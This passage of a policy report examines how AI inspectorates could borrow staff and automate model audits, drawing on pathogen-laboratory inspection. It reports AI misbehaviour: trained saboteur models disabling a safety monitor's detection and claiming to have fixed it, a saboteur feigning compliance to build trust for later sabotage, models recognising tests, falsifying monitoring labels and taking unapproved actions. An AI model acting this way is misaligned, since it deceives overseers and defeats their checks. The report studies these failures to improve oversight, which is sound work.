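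In April, Andrew Muir, the minister in charge of DAERA, told the Northern Ireland Assembly that there was no evidence of any breach or "existential risk" to public or animal health, but that AFBI needed to make significant improvements (DAERA, *Statement on the Agri-Food and Biosciences Institute*, 2026). AFBI had drawn up an action plan with named people responsible for each step. Muir also announced a senior oversight board and a follow-up inspection by HSE within two months.

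By the summer, AFBI was not testing for bird flu or bluetongue. The Irish Farmers Journal's *Disease testing done outside of NI, MLAs told* reports that bird flu samples were going to a specialist laboratory at Weybridge in England, and bluetongue samples to an Irish government laboratory in County Kildare. Brian Dooher, DAERA's chief vet, told an Assembly committee that about half a dozen bird flu samples had gone to Weybridge in two months, and all were negative. He hoped AFBI could resume bluetongue testing after another HSE inspection in August. For bird flu, he wanted vets to do post-mortems on farms before sending samples to AFBI, and hoped to have this system ready for the next high-risk season.

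HSE's advice therefore changed what AFBI did, even though HSE could not order the change. The change probably took longer than it would have in Great Britain, where an HSE inspector can prohibit dangerous work. DAERA also had a reason to hesitate over bluetongue, because sending thousands of samples elsewhere would have slowed its response to the outbreak. Sending half a dozen bird flu samples by ferry was much less trouble. It is unclear exactly when AFBI stopped the bird flu testing, so the case doesn't show whether DAERA acted promptly on HSE's most urgent advice.

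### Australia, the United States and smallpox

Australia gives its borrowed inspectors much more power. The Australian Centre for Disease Control runs a scheme for pathogens and toxins that terrorists might use. Its inspectors come from the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator, which oversees work with genetically modified organisms. According to the Australian CDC's *SSBA* (2026), a guideline for laboratories, each inspector carries an identity card for the scheme and can search premises and seize evidence with a warrant under the National Health Security Act. Most inspections, however, take place with the laboratory's consent.

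After a visit, the inspectors send their findings to an official at the Australian CDC, who reviews them before the laboratory receives a letter. The inspectors can insist on seeing something if a laboratory refuses, which DAERA's visitors cannot do, but they do not decide what happens next. The Australian CDC can order a laboratory to dispose of a pathogen or forbid a particular person to handle it. Australia thus needs only one group of inspectors with biosafety training for two sets of rules.

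The American programme ran into trouble because CDC, which lent the inspectors, also owned some of the laboratories, so APHIS inspectors sometimes relied on CDC colleagues to inspect CDC. APHIS had a similar conflict because it is part of the Agriculture Department, so the agencies agreed in March 2015 that CDC would lead inspections of all laboratories the department owned. APHIS still led at least three of these inspections that year, including one at a laboratory it owned. Its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the change, and the programme had no process for checking compliance.

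Inspectors also sometimes asked scientists elsewhere in CDC and APHIS about unfamiliar techniques or equipment. Programme officials said they tried to limit this because it could create further conflicts of interest. A microbiologist on loan from a university could have given the same help without coming from the agency under inspection.

The World Health Organization (WHO) borrows experts to inspect the only two laboratories allowed to keep smallpox virus, one at CDC in Atlanta and one at Vector, a Russian state research centre in Siberia. It normally inspects each every two years. WHO has no permanent inspectorate for this work, so it assembles a team for each visit from its own staff and outside biosafety specialists. Many of these specialists work for public bodies in other countries, which in effect lend them to WHO for a single visit rather than a long secondment. WHO publishes the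 teams' reports with sensitive details removed. It cannot close either laboratory, but two rival governments have accepted foreign experts at some of their most sensitive sites for years, perhaps because both face the same inspection.

### How an AI body can borrow people

The AI bodies can already use several legal routes, which differ mainly in whether a company may lend its staff.

| Route | Who can take part | Who pays | Usual limit |
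|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment to AISI | Staff of companies, universities and public bodies | Negotiable | Two years |
| Guest researcher at NIST | Staff of companies, universities and public bodies | Usually the home employer | Set by agreement |
| Loan under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | Negotiable | Two years, extendable to four |
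| US expert or consultant appointment | Anyone, including company staff | The agency, or the home employer if the expert waives government pay | None for occasional work |
| US appointment for a "critical hiring need" | Anyone, including company staff | The agency | 30 days, extendable to 60 in any 12 months |
| Seconded national expert at the EU AI Office | Mainly staff of national governments, with exceptions for some research bodies | The home employer pays the salary and the Commission adds an allowance | Four years |

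Britain's route is the most flexible because civil service rules allow secondments without open competition, so AISI can borrow a particular person without advertising a job. It has drawn on universities since it began as a taskforce in 2023. That year Yarin Gal, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, became its research director while keeping his post there.

NIST has long hosted guest researchers, who work in its laboratories but generally remain employees of another organisation. This arrangement suits joint research, such as designing a better test of a model's chemistry knowledge, but is less suited to inspection, because guests are not federal officials and could not make decisions on the government's behalf.

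The EU's secondment route favours people who already work for governments. A French or Dutch cybersecurity agency could lend the AI Office someone who has investigated companies before and would need little training in public law. As a seconded national expert, that person would also avoid the entry exam for contract agents. However, European governments have few AI evaluators to spare, and companies such as the French developer Mistral cannot normally lend staff this way.

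US agencies already borrow academics under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The National Science Foundation has for decades borrowed university scientists to help choose which research to fund, and its rules bar them from handling applications from their own universities. CAISI could use the same law to borrow experts from METR or a university computer science department. The lender must have employed the person for at least 90 days. A borrowed expert may lead a project but may not supervise federal employees.

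### Mobilising experts in a crisis

The Institute for Law & AI has the most detailed plan for borrowing American experts quickly. The plan is for emergencies, such as the theft of a leading model's weights or an AI agent that escapes its controls and spreads across networks. The government would need outside specialists within days or weeks, for perhaps a few months at most, but even its faster hiring routes usually take three to six months.

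The Institute considers three of the routes in the table most promising, though each has a serious gap. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets the agency and the lender split the cost however they like, and the lender can keep paying the whole salary. But the law excludes independent researchers and companies, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic. An agency must check that each new lender is a nonprofit, but can do so only once it has a particular person in mind. Once a lender has passed, every other agency can rely on the result.

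A lender can also end the loan at any time, even during an emergency. A university whose own systems were under attack might want its security researchers back when the government needed them most. One expert told the Institute that universities can be reluctant to release academics even in normal times with plenty of notice.

Expert and consultant appointments are open to people from companies, but appointees may not do the work of the agency's regular employees or cover staff shortages. This rule would be a serious obstacle for CAISSI, which could not use the appointments simply to get more model evaluators because its regular employees do that work. It could use them for a skill it lacks, such as tracing how thieves copied a set of weights. Experts may waive government pay and keep their normal salary. Those paid by the government could receive up to about $163,000 a year in 2025.

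Schedule A, a group of exceptions to normal federal hiring, places fewer restrictions on the work. Agencies could use its category for critical needs to bring someone in within days or a couple of weeks, but for no more than 60 days in a year. Another category lets them employ university staff for up to 130 working days a year. The government's personnel office can create new categories without waiting for Congress, so an exception for AI emergencies might be the easiest reform.

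The Institute would combine such appointments with the status of "special government employee", which is for people expected to work no more than 130 days in a year. These employees face somewhat lighter ethics rules and can keep their outside salary while they serve.

Security clearances could still delay borrowed inspectors. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and the highest clearances can take more than a year. Generally only US citizens can get a clearance, but noncitizens earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022. Past drug use also disqualifies some candidates.

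The Institute's main proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would recruit and clear its members in advance, train them together and call them up in an emergency. They would receive pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. If that protection included a right to leave for duty, their employers could not keep them at work during a crisis. The Institute suggests that the White House, NIST, or the departments of Energy or Homeland Security could house the corps. The US Army tried something similar on a very small scale in 2025, when it made four technology executives, including one from Meta and one from OpenAI, part-time officers in its reserve.

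A reserve corps would add less to routine inspection. If 50 reservists each served 30 days a year, they would provide about as much working time as six or seven full-time inspectors, and they would spend some of it learning what had changed since their last visit. But after an incident such as the attack by OpenAI models on Hugging Face, 50 people who already had clearance and knew one another could more than double CAISSI's staff within a week.

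### Which tasks suit borrowed staff?

HSE could send two people to Stormont for three days because they were already inspectors who knew how to question staff, which documents to request and how to link each failure to a licensing condition. A professor of machine learning would arrive without this knowledge. HSE takes two years to train a scientist as an inspector, which is as long as an initial loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

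Borrowed academics and nonprofit staff are therefore most useful for technical work with a clear end. A virologist could spend three months writing questions that distinguish laboratory skill from textbook knowledge. A security researcher could spend a few weeks trying to break a model's safeguards. Permanent staff can check the results by giving the questions to other virologists or by repeating the attack. Borrowed specialists could also train the permanent staff, which would keep their knowledge current better than an occasional conference would.

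Borrowed inspectors are a poor fit for work that depends on continuity. An inspector who checks whether a company has kept a promise needs to know what it promised a year ago and what excuses it has given since. Permanent officials should also decide on fines, because they will still be there if the company appeals.

Incident investigations can use both borrowed and permanent staff. Borrowed experts can do the technical part, which may last only a few weeks and need skills that no small inspectorate can keep on staff, such as detailed knowledge of one type of chip. A permanent investigator should still run the case, because a company may challenge how the team collected its evidence.

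### Company staff and their rivals' secrets

Frontier developers have the largest supply of suitable people. An engineer who has built one company's safeguards would probably be very good at finding holes in another's. But suppose Google lent this engineer to a government team for six months to test an unreleased OpenAI model. The engineer would see what the model could do, where it failed and perhaps how OpenAI had trained it. A promise of confidentiality can stop the engineer from copying documents, but they would still remember which approaches worked. A cooling-off period would not help, because someone on secondment is meant to go straight back to their employer.

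OpenAI would have good reason to object to an inspector employed by a competitor. It already restricts what Transluce may publish, even though Transluce does not sell a competing model. A body that relies on voluntary access, as AISI and CAISI do, could lose that access by bringing in such an inspector. The EU AI Office could insist on access, but a company that feared a leak might show it as little as the law allowed.

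Secondees face a worse conflict of interest when they inspect their own employer, because they expect to work for the same managers again within months. American law bars government employees from working on matters that affect their own finances or those of an outside employer, and special government employees need a waiver like anyone else. The ban clearly covers inspecting the home company. It could also cover inspecting a close rival, since a report that delays the rival's model may bring customers to the home company.

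The restrictions can also apply after people return to their employers. MIT's lawyers interpret the limits on former officials cautiously, and warn staff that working on a matter for the government will keep them from working on the same matter at MIT. A safety researcher might turn down a month of government work if it meant giving up a project at their university.

If company staff cannot inspect their own employer or its main rivals, they can do little inspection work. They could help write tests without seeing the results, teach methods, or examine models whose weights anyone can download. Examining those models exposes no secrets, but an OpenAI employee still has an interest in finding that a free Chinese competitor is dangerous, so someone else should check the conclusions. An inspectorate that wants a developer's engineer to do more than this should hire the engineer outright and require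 them to sell their shares.

University staff have fewer such conflicts, but some consult for developers, receive research money from them or own shares in start-ups. A doctoral student may hope for a job at Anthropic in a year. The inspectorate should ask borrowed academics to make the same declarations as its own staff.

### Who pays, and what stays behind

Borrowing an inspector can cost a government little. At Anthropic's average spending per employee, 30 working days of one person's time cost about $170,000, including equity. The government would pay roughly $20,000 for the same 30 days at the federal pay limit for experts, or nothing if the company kept paying the salary. This would remove most of the pay gap, but a regulated company would be paying an inspector.

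A university that pays the salary creates less of a problem, but it loses a teacher or researcher, so it will not want to do this often. Charitable foundations can also fund a staff loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act by giving the money to the lender. An inspectorate would do better to reimburse universities from its own budget or a levy on developers, because it could then choose the person it needed rather than take whoever was offered at no charge.

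Lending inspectors also takes time away from a regulator's own work. The two inspectors at Stormont spent a combined six working days there, not counting the preparation, the report and the promised return visit. HSE's small unit could not do this every week without neglecting laboratories in Great Britain.

After borrowed inspectors leave, the regulator has to rely mostly on what they wrote down. HSE set out its findings under the numbered conditions in its guidance, explained what each condition requires and told DAERA what the laboratory needed to do, so DAERA could follow up without asking the two inspectors what they had meant. HSE can also send someone else next time. But a professor who goes back to a university may be too busy to answer questions about an evaluation.

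An AI inspectorate should require borrowed staff to hand over working code, full records of test runs, including failed attempts, and an explanation of their choices. It should also pair each of them with a permanent employee who can rerun the test on the next model. Otherwise, when a borrowed expert leaves, the inspectorate is left with only a score for a model that its developer may replace within months.

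### Could countries share an AI inspectorate?

AI seems better suited to shared inspection than pathogens are. A laboratory at Stormont has to satisfy one licensing authority, but the same AI model is sold in London, Brussels and Washington, where three public bodies may each build tests for the same dangerous abilities. AISI's technical staff, the AI Office's safety unit and the staff that CAISSI's budget would cover add up to at least 160 people. Pooling them would free some of them from repeating one another's work, though it would not add any experts.

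In April 2024, Britain and the United States signed an agreement that covered joint testing and possible exchanges of staff. Later that year, their AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, with both companies' consent.

Enforcement makes sharing evaluators harder. CAISI has a duty to resist burdensome foreign regulation, so it is unlikely to lend evaluators who might help the EU fine an American company. Britain has no such policy, but AISI depends on companies' goodwill. If its evaluators also worked for the AI Office, OpenAI might reasonably worry that information it gave AISI voluntarily would reach the EU. The EU also has to protect the confidential information it collects under the AI Act, and some of AISI's national-security work is secret.

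A narrower arrangement could follow the one between HSE and DAERA. AISI's evaluators would accompany AI Office staff on a particular case, test the model against a standard both had agreed beforehand, and send their advice to the Commission, which would decide what to do. The AI Act's provision allowing the Commission to appoint independent experts might provide a legal basis. The AI Office would need to keep enough specialists of its own to understand the advice and defend it in court. It should also send them to every important meeting, which DAERA could not manage at Stormont.

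Smaller countries have the most to gain from pooling inspectors. A government that can afford only three evaluators cannot assess the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control by itself. It could lend all three to a joint team, much as countries contribute specialists to WHO's smallpox inspections, and receive the team's findings on every model the team tests.

Countries could also accept each other's findings without sharing staff, as medicines regulators do. The EU and the United States rely on each other's inspections of many drug factories, but American officials first assessed each EU country's inspectorate, which took about five years. AI bodies could not wait that long, because the tests would be out of date before the assessments ended. AISI and the AI Office could start by repeating each other's tests on two or three models and comparing the results.

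## How much of the inspection could be automated?

Software could reduce the number of inspectors an inspectorate needs, whereas pooling spreads the same inspectors over more work. Computers already run much of AI testing, often very cheaply. But software is best at tasks that produce a number, and the history of pathogen inspection shows that inspections can suffer when inspectors spend too much time on such tasks.

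### Counting vials

Many of the experts and laboratory staff whom GAO consulted in 2017 worried about how long inspectors spent counting vials and going through inventory records, since a count would miss a thief who took only a tiny amount. Laboratory staff also complained of slow record checks that seemed even less useful, such as making sure that a "Rob" in one document was the registered "Robert".

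Inspectors with heavy workloads and constant travel therefore had less time to find out whether people worked safely. The government had set up the programme after bioterrorism attacks, and senior APHIS officials told GAO that they had a mandate to focus on security. Yet laboratories had reported no thefts since reporting became compulsory in 2003, and the best-known failures of 2014 and 2015 were accidents. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no thefts occurred, because nobody would notice the kind of theft that worried the experts. Still, some experts thought that inspectors had paid too little attention to whether laboratory procedures worked, which may have contributed to the accidents.

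Security was also easier to check. Two inspectors will agree on whether a vial is in the freezer, but judging whether a technician tends to open the centrifuge too soon takes longer, and the laboratory can dispute the judgement. An inspector with two days and a long checklist will naturally finish the items that have clear answers.

Automation could make this problem better or worse. If software counts the vials and managers give the saved hours to interviews, inspection improves. If managers cut staff instead, the vials still get counted but the inspectorate loses the inspectors' judgement. Managers will be more tempted to cut staff in AI inspection, because software can hold thousands of test conversations overnight and produce a precise score.

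### Databases and building sensors

A database can instantly match different forms of a name, such as Rob and Robert. If a laboratory puts barcodes on its vials, it can also compare its stock with its records every day, so inspectors need only check a sample of the vials. Both systems would save microbiologists time, though neither would detect the theft of a trace amount of material.

Databases could also help a regulator decide where to look. CDC's internal reviewers recommended in 2015 that the programme analyse its inspection data to see which findings were associated with risk. Two years later, officials told GAO that they lacked the tools and hoped a new database would provide them, but they gave no plan for when or how to do the analysis. Auditors had also found that CDC's risk assessment left out some useful variables, such as whether a laboratory had already reported losing or releasing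 a pathogen, and better software cannot correct for such omissions.

Sensors are well suited to checking a laboratory's engineering. A gauge that records the air pressure in a level 3 laboratory every minute can reveal a fault when no inspector is there, and an inspector could read a year of these records before travelling. Someone still has to confirm that the gauge works and is in the right place. A sensor could also have recorded the worker in HSE's tularaemia scenario opening the centrifuge. But it could not have shown whether the worker was rushed, badly trained or doing what everyone else did, and the remedy depends on the reason.

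### How software examines an AI model

An AI model is easier to examine automatically than a laboratory because it is software. An inspector can run many copies at once and put each in a different situation. Anthropic turned to automated auditing because the range of possible behaviours had grown far beyond what researchers could test by hand. In October 2025 it released Petri, a free auditing tool, and it has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says AISI made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

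An audit of this kind starts with a short written instruction giving an AI model, called the auditor, a situation to test. The instruction might be to ask the target, the model under examination, to repair a faulty safety monitor and see whether the target weakens the monitor instead. The auditor turns the instruction into a full scenario. It plays the user, invents files and error messages, and makes up results when the target tries to use a tool, so the target can appear to delete a database without touching a real one. The auditor continues for several turns and can change its approach if the target behaves well.

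Another model, the judge, reads each transcript and scores it for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests. Software then averages the scores and writes a summary. A person reads the most worrying transcripts and decides whether each one shows a real problem, an innocent mistake or a badly designed scenario.

To test hacking ability, examiners build a simulated computer network, give the target model real tools and let it attack. These tests need less judgement to grade, because software can check whether the model reached a protected part of the network. Deception is harder to grade, which is why tools like Petri need a judge.

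### What auditing agents can find

Researchers test auditing agents by training a fault into a model and seeing whether the agent finds it. The main published detection rates come from *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025), *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic staff worked on all three.

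| Study | What the agent had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Uncover one model's hidden goal | 13% of attempts by a single agent, 42% when many agents pooled their findings |
| Anthropic | Build a test that distinguishes models with a certain behaviour from models without it | 88% of attempts |
| Anthropic | Find ten planted behaviours by open-ended probing | 7 of 10 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Distinguish three saboteurs from two harmless models | 1 of 3 saboteurs flagged by the agent alone; all five models correct with a human |
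| Sheshadri and colleagues | Identify the hidden behaviour in each of 56 models | 35.5% of attempts using chat alone, 58.0% with the best extra tool |

The saboteur study gives the clearest picture of what the human adds. Treutlein and colleagues trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 instructions. Sam Bowman, who also reviews Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to sort five models into saboteurs and harmless ones. He got all five right, which someone tossing a coin for each model would do one time in 32.

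The agent missed two of the saboteurs even though it had collected the evidence. The judge almost always flagged sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but the software then averaged the scores and summarised thousands of transcripts, which obscured the few flagged cases. Bowman found these cases by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. In one, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor made the monitor's detection functions return nothing, then reported that it had fixed the fault.

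AISI's recent tools are for the same stage of the work. According to AISI, the open-source program Transect helps evaluators follow what an agent did, choose which parts to investigate and check their interpretation against the transcript. It makes a specialist's work faster, but the specialist is still needed. Another tool, optstop, saves computing power by ending a series of test runs once the estimate is precise enough (AISI).

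*AuditBench* is a harder test because its designers also trained the models not to admit to their hidden behaviours, which included flattery and secret political loyalties. The best tool had a second model write many different openings for the target model to continue. It worked in more than 80% of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. Its advantage mostly disappeared on models that had learned from examples and had the stronger training against confession. Giving the agent summaries from Petri lowered its success rate slightly, to 30.9%, although the summaries helped a lot with one behaviour, excessive deference to users. An inspectorate would therefore want several tools and someone who knew when to use each.

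These agents ran on models that are now old. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as their investigator, and a stronger model would probably find more. But the targets were also weaker than today's frontier models, which may be better at hiding things.

### False alarms

A regulator also needs to know how often a tool flags a harmless model. There is much less evidence on this. The saboteur study included only two harmless models, which is far too few to estimate a false alarm rate. Bowman cleared both because he gave each a less than 50% chance of being a saboteur, but he saw signs in them that a real audit would have followed up. One had written a clearly false report when its job was to monitor another AI.

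*AuditBench* cannot supply one, because each of its 56 models has a planted behaviour. Its scoring is also generous, since the agent makes ten guesses and succeeds if another AI model judges any of them correct, whereas a regulator could not send a developer ten accusations in the hope that one was true.

Even a fairly low false alarm rate would create a lot of work if serious faults are rare. Suppose an inspectorate audits 40 models a year, two of which have a dangerous hidden fault. A tool that detects 58% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound models would raise about five alarms, only one of them real, and would miss the other faulty model. These numbers are illustrative, but following up an automated audit needs people who can tell real alarms from false ones.

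### A test that costs $168

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, in every run they completed, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Twelve runs at that price cost about $2,000, less than a day of an Anthropic employee's time if equity is included.

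Building the test cost far more than running it. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Neither AISI nor Constantin gives the size of the team, but it surely had more than one person. Even one person at the midpoint of AISI's technical pay scale would have earned about £44,000 in five months, enough to pay for some 350 median runs.

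The network was difficult to build because it had to be realistic. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a test of whether models can find their own way into a network whose design had passed a security review. If the builders had accidentally left an obvious hole, a successful attack would have revealed little about the models.

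AISI disclosed that an error in the setup had given the models more access at the start than it intended. The network also had no staff defending it during the attack, and OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking were switched off. A computer would have recorded 12 successes out of 12 regardless. Specialists had to find the error, decide how much it mattered and judge whether the result still supported OpenAI's own rating of the models' hacking ability as "Critical", which AISI thought it did.

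The test is already too easy, so specialists will soon have to build a harder one. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that his team had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". If AISI has to replace each test after a few models, building tests will account for most of its costs, however cheap running them becomes.

AI may soon do more of the construction as well. Anthropic's agent built working behavioural tests in 88% of attempts in 2025, and a model that can break into a well-defended network could presumably search a new one for setup errors before the real test. This would save a great deal of engineering time. But someone independent of the model would still need to decide whether the simulated company resembled the real ones attackers might target.

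Automated runs also need supervision because the tests themselves can cause accidents, which is rarely a concern in laboratory inspections. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AISI found an agent taking unapproved actions. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access, so it had not escaped. AISI said it had never before seen the risks of autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting, and it notified GitHub, the software platform involved. By October it had tightened the security of its test environment but said that some work remained.

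### Models that recognise a test

Laboratories can tidy up before an inspection if they know when it is coming. In February 2017 the American programme decided to make all its visits between registration renewals unannounced. An AI model can sometimes recognise even an unannounced test from artificial details, such as an implausible company or a file that seems too convenient. If it then behaves better than usual, the examiner learns little about how it normally behaves.

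One of the saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained shows how a model could mislead an automated judge. The auditor, playing an employee, demanded that the saboteur release another AI model without permission. The saboteur refused after reasoning privately that the request might be a test and that refusing would build trust, which it could use for sabotage later. A judge that looked only at the action would have given it a good score. Its motive was visible in its reasoning this time, but Anthropic researchers have found that models do not always write down their real reasons.

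An AI agent can learn a lot about its operators from inside a sealed test environment. In April 2026, AISI put an agent in one and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Developers of auditing tools have responded by making tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and safeguards against models recognizing tests. The third version, released in May 2026, has an add-on called Dish, which runs tests with the model's real standing instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic researchers have also developed a measure of how easily someone can tell a test transcript from a real one.

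These methods work best with material that only the developer has. The EU AI Office could demand that material, while AISI and CAISI have to ask for it. An inspectorate with legal access could also use software to search records of the model's ordinary work inside the company, where there is no test for the model to recognise. This would raise questions about privacy and trade secrets, which a public body with a legal duty of confidentiality may be better placed to handle than a private assessor.

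### Who supplies the tools?

Anthropic, which created Petri, is one of the companies that AI inspectorates are supposed to examine. In May 2026 it handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, so that users would see the tool's results as neutral. Petri is also open source, so anyone can check the code for bias. Together, the handover and the open code resolve most concerns about who controls the software.

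Anthropic runs the automated auditing tool Petri on each new Claude model before release, so an inspector who ran it with the same settings would mostly repeat a test the company had already run. That would help confirm that the company had reported its results honestly, but it would be unlikely to find much new. Petri's standard scenarios are also public, and a developer could train a model to do well on them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the scenarios cover a fairly narrow set of situations, many of them about opportunities for serious sabotage. An inspectorate therefore needs staff who can write its own scenarios and keep them secret.

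The auditor and judge are a harder problem, since both have to be capable AI models and the most capable ones come from frontier developers. If a company's model grades its successor, it may overlook faults that both acquired from similar training, and might even conceal the successor's faults. The judge's whole job is to produce accurate labels for monitoring AI, but in July 2026 Anthropic published case studies of misbehaviour by models from several developers that included falsifying such labels.

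An automated auditor's own safeguards can also interfere with an inspection. *ANCHOR* (2026) presents a newer system that examines AI agents by having an auditor play a user who wants to cause serious harm. The paper argues that existing auditors refuse this role or play it badly, so they underestimate how much harm the agent would do. To avoid this, an inspectorate may need a leading model without its usual safeguards, which again only a developer can provide.

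Using judges from two or three competing developers would reduce the risk of shared faults. Anthropic and OpenAI set some precedent for working across companies when they assessed each other's models in 2025. The inspectorate could also add transcripts with known faults to each batch to test whether the judges catch them, and a person could read a random sample of the transcripts the judges passed. If the person read 300 of these and found nothing wrong, the inspectorate could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the passed transcripts contained a problem. At three minutes per transcript, the reading would take 15 hours.

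This check is affordable, but it covers only the scenarios that someone thought to test. Anthropic describes evaluations like Petri as "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

### What testing a model cannot reveal

Part of an inspection concerns the company rather than its models. An automated audit of a model cannot show whether the developer monitors every copy it runs, whether managers rushed a safety review, or whether a former employee still has access to the weights.

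Software could help with parts of an inspection, such as comparing a safety report with the underlying test records and listing every discrepancy. METR noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". A current model would probably have caught the error too if given the original responses. Zero Energy suggests that an inspectorate could use AI agents to attack a developer's systems, with permission and under close supervision. That would test the network's defences, but not whether an employee could carry a copy of the weights out of the building or whether guards check badges at the data centre.

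Interviews are the least promising part to automate. An AI system could ask the questions, transcribe the answers and flag contradictions between engineers. But people who admit to skipping a safety step take a risk, and may want to know who will hear about it and what will happen to them. An experienced inspector can answer those questions, notice a hesitation and go back to it after the manager has left the room.

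### Which jobs would shrink?

Automation could greatly reduce the staff needed to run standard tests, sort transcripts and compare documents. Bowman spent two hours on five models, or 24 minutes each. A real audit would take longer because he would have followed up suspicious signs, but reading 2,100 transcripts at three minutes each would have taken one person about 13 eight-hour days. Small bodies such as CAISSI would benefit most, since they could examine many more models with their existing staff.

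Extra work would use up some of the staff time that automation saves. When tests require less labor, an inspectorate can examine every new version of a model instead of a few important ones, and each extra audit produces more alarms to investigate. Inspection would still improve, even if the number of staff stayed the same.

Automation would do much less to reduce the number of staff needed to design new tests, check that they work and investigate alarms. It also wouldn't replace many of the people who interview employees, assess physical security or decide whether to order a company to act. A company that faces a large fine will want to question the person responsible for the finding, who would need to justify it with more than a high score from a judge model.

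Automation makes recruitment harder in one respect. It takes over standard tests and routine transcript reading, which junior staff can do, and governments have the best chance of hiring junior staff. The work left over needs people like Bowman, who has reviewed enough models to know which odd transcript matters, and frontier developers pay them the most. If software does all the routine reading, an inspectorate will also need another way to give junior staff that experience, perhaps by having them audit models with planted faults before they work on real ones.
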